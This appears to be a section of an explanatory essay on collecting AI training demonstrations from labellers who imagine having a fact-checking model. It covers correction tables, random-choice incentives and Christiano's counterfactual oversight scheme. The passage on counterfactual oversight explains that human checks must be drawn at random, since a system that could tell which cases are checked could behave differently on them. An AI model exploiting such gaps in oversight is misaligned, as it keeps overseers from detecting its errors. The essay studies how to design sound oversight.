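Correcting the averages can even make individual demonstrations worse. Take a labeller who reviews 100 draft answers and decides whether each is good enough to train on. She first reviews them while imagining that she has a model to check the facts, and later reviews them with the model. The figures are invented:

| | Accepts with the model | Rejects with the model | Total |
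|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts when imagining it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rejects when imagining it | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

She accepts 60 drafts when she imagines having access and 45 when she actually has it. The totals differ by 15, but she changes her decision on 25 drafts, 20 from accept to reject and five from reject to accept.

A developer who knows only the two totals might apply a flat correction by turning 15 of the 60 accepted drafts into rejections at random. This makes the acceptance rate exactly right, but it adds mistakes. With the model, the labeller would have rejected only a third of the accepted drafts, so the correction fixes about five mistakes and creates about ten, raising the number of wrong decisions from 25 to about 30.

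Choosing the 15 drafts by certainty could do better. If k of them are real mistakes, 40 − 2k decisions are wrong after the correction, so it helps only if k is at least eight. Even if all 15 are real mistakes, the rate is right but ten decisions, a tenth of the total, are still wrong. She should have rejected five of those drafts and accepted the other five.

If the developer has all of the table's figures, she can use them without creating new mistakes. She could leave every decision unchanged but treat each imagined "accept" as having a two-thirds chance of being right and each imagined "reject" as having a one-in-eight chance of being wrong. The expected number of acceptances is then 40 + 5 = 45, which is the correct total. These chances accurately reflect what she knows, but they don't show which 25 decisions are wrong. A model trained on them alone would still accept the same 60 drafts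 if it had to accept or reject each one.

Both corrections depend on knowing which way the totals differ. If the labeller had accepted 45 drafts while imagining the model and 60 with it, turning acceptances into rejections would also have made the rate worse. Most of the payment experiments found overstatement, which gives some guidance about direction. There is no similar body of evidence about labellers, and the few studies of AI use found errors in both directions. People understated how often they would use a chatbot but overstated how much time it would save.

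### Carrying out a random share of choices

Someone has to use the real model on at least some of the items to find out which are wrong. Economists do something similar when they ask people to make many choices, then pick one at random and carry out only that one, as Holt and Laury did with their gambles. Since any choice might be the one that counts, people have a reason to take all of them seriously.

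*PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a collection of ready-made pages for experiments, includes a method that encourages honest rankings. A person ranks a set of options. The researcher then picks two at random and gives her the one she ranked higher. If she puts any option in the wrong place, she risks getting something she likes less, and she can't gain anything.

The incentive weakens as the number of choices grows. If a careless answer would cost someone $3 and has a one-in-ten chance of counting, carelessness costs her 30 cents on average. This may partly explain why Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that paying one participant in ten was a poor substitute for paying everyone.

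Carrying out a labeller's choice could mean requiring her to do what she said she would, such as consult the model and check its sources. This would discourage empty promises, but it would record her keeping a promise, which may differ from what she would have done freely. For a faithful target, it is better to give her the model on the chosen items and let her use it however she likes.

The developer might also want to reward accurate guesses. The toolbox suggests paying people a fixed sum, such as $10, if their guess about a number is exactly right. But a labeller who earns a bonus when her imagined verdict matches her later one controls both, so the easiest way to earn it is to ignore the model and repeat her imagined verdict. Paying her to predict a colleague's assisted verdicts would remove that temptation, though it would test how well she knows her colleague rather than herself.

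### Christiano's counterfactual oversight

Christiano's counterfactual oversight uses the same kind of random draw to supervise an automated system. Each decision goes through these steps:

1. The system reaches a decision that calls for human feedback.
2. It predicts what feedback a person would give if someone consulted them.
3. It draws a random number that gives a small chance of consultation. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000.
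4. If the draw comes up, a person looks at the case and gives feedback, perhaps long after the decision.
5. The system uses its prediction in making the decision whether or not the draw comes up. When there is real feedback, it learns from the difference.

The prediction concerns something that might really happen, so it is regularly tested against what does happen. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that restates the idea in machine learning terms, quotes Christiano on why the cases a person sees must be chosen at random. If the system can't tell in advance which cases a person will see, those cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that predicts well on the cases people check should also predict well on the others.

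A labeller could write imagined answers to every question, after which the developer would draw a random sample of the questions and have her answer those again with the real model. The developer would have to draw the sample after the labeller had written her imagined answers, or she might take more care over the ones that someone would check. The sample would show how often the two answers differ, and a program could learn from these examples to predict her assisted answers.

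Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of a decision and testing whether an AI or a human is better at predicting the result of long deliberation. A developer could similarly use the sample to test whether a labeller's imagined answers or a program's predictions are closer to her assisted answers, using only questions the program hasn't learned from. If the program's predictions are closer, there is little point in asking her to imagine how she would answer with assistance.

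*Counterfactual Oracles* adds the condition that the system's prediction must not influence the person who supplies the feedback. This condition is sensible, given how strongly an AI's answer swayed the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues, but it is harder to meet with labellers, who make the prediction themselves. A labeller who has already written that the juice is safe may defend that answer against the model's reply. To test for this, the developer could have her answer some questions with the model without imagining it first. If she accepts 45% of drafts that way and 52% after imagining the model, her first answers are probably influencing her second ones.

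### What a random sample costs

Suppose an imagined answer costs $1 and an assisted one costs $10, because the model is expensive and reading its replies takes time. Assisted answers to 100,000 questions would cost $1 million. Imagined answers to all of them, plus assisted answers to a random 1,000, would cost $110,000. If the two kinds of answers differ on about a quarter of questions, the sample would be large enough to estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points.

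The precision depends on the number of sampled questions and hardly at all on the total. A sample of 1,000 is just as informative about ten million questions as about 100,000, so the method takes less human effort per question as a project grows. Christiano notes that many similar systems could share the same feedback, which would reduce the effort per system even further. He also thinks there is a limit to how rarely a system can consult people, because they have to do the task often enough to stay competent and a weak predictor needs many examples.

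A random sample is much worse at finding rare mistakes. If a labeller's guess is dangerously wrong on one question in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including such a case. A developer who knows where dangerous mistakes are likely, such as in questions about drug interactions, can sample those questions more heavily, but then has to correct for this when calculating overall rates.

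Checking a sample also corrects only the wrong decisions in that sample, unless they reveal a pattern. In the example with 100 drafts, letting the labeller use the model on a random 20 would uncover about five of the 25 wrong decisions and leave about 20 among the other 80 drafts. If most of the five were about medicines, the developer could send the remaining drafts about medicines to the model. If the five had nothing in common, she would know roughly how many wrong decisions were left but not which drafts they were in.

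### When the model changes or does not exist yet

Old samples show what people did with an old model. Counterfactual oversight deals with this by continuing to learn, so its predictions eventually adjust. But *Counterfactual Oracles* warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly while it adjusts. The adjustment time depends on the sampling rate. A system that makes a million decisions a day and consults people on 0.001% of them gets ten answers a day, so it would need 100 days to collect 1,000, and its developer might replace the model again before then.

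The obvious remedy is to consult people more often after each change. Raising the rate to 0.1% for one day would provide the 1,000 answers that day. The developer could also rerun some questions from earlier samples to see whether the new model changes people's answers enough to matter. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 showed that a change of model can matter a great deal.

If the model doesn't exist yet, nobody can carry out the random share of consultations. Christiano allows for a system that never consults anyone, but he prefers to assume real consultations because they give the predictor a concrete experiment to predict. Without any consultations, a developer can't tell a good prediction from a bad one. Until the model exists, she could have a human expert play its part on the sampled questions.

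A developer could also postpone the sample. Christiano points out that people can give feedback long after a decision, and the same applies to demonstrations. A developer who expects a model next year could collect imagined answers now. Once the model arrives, she could choose a random 1,000 questions for the labellers to answer again with it before any training starts. Deciding beforehand how much disagreement is too much would help, since a developer who has already paid for 100,000 answers will be reluctant to discard them. If the disagreement exceeds that limit, she can still collect new answers with the model.
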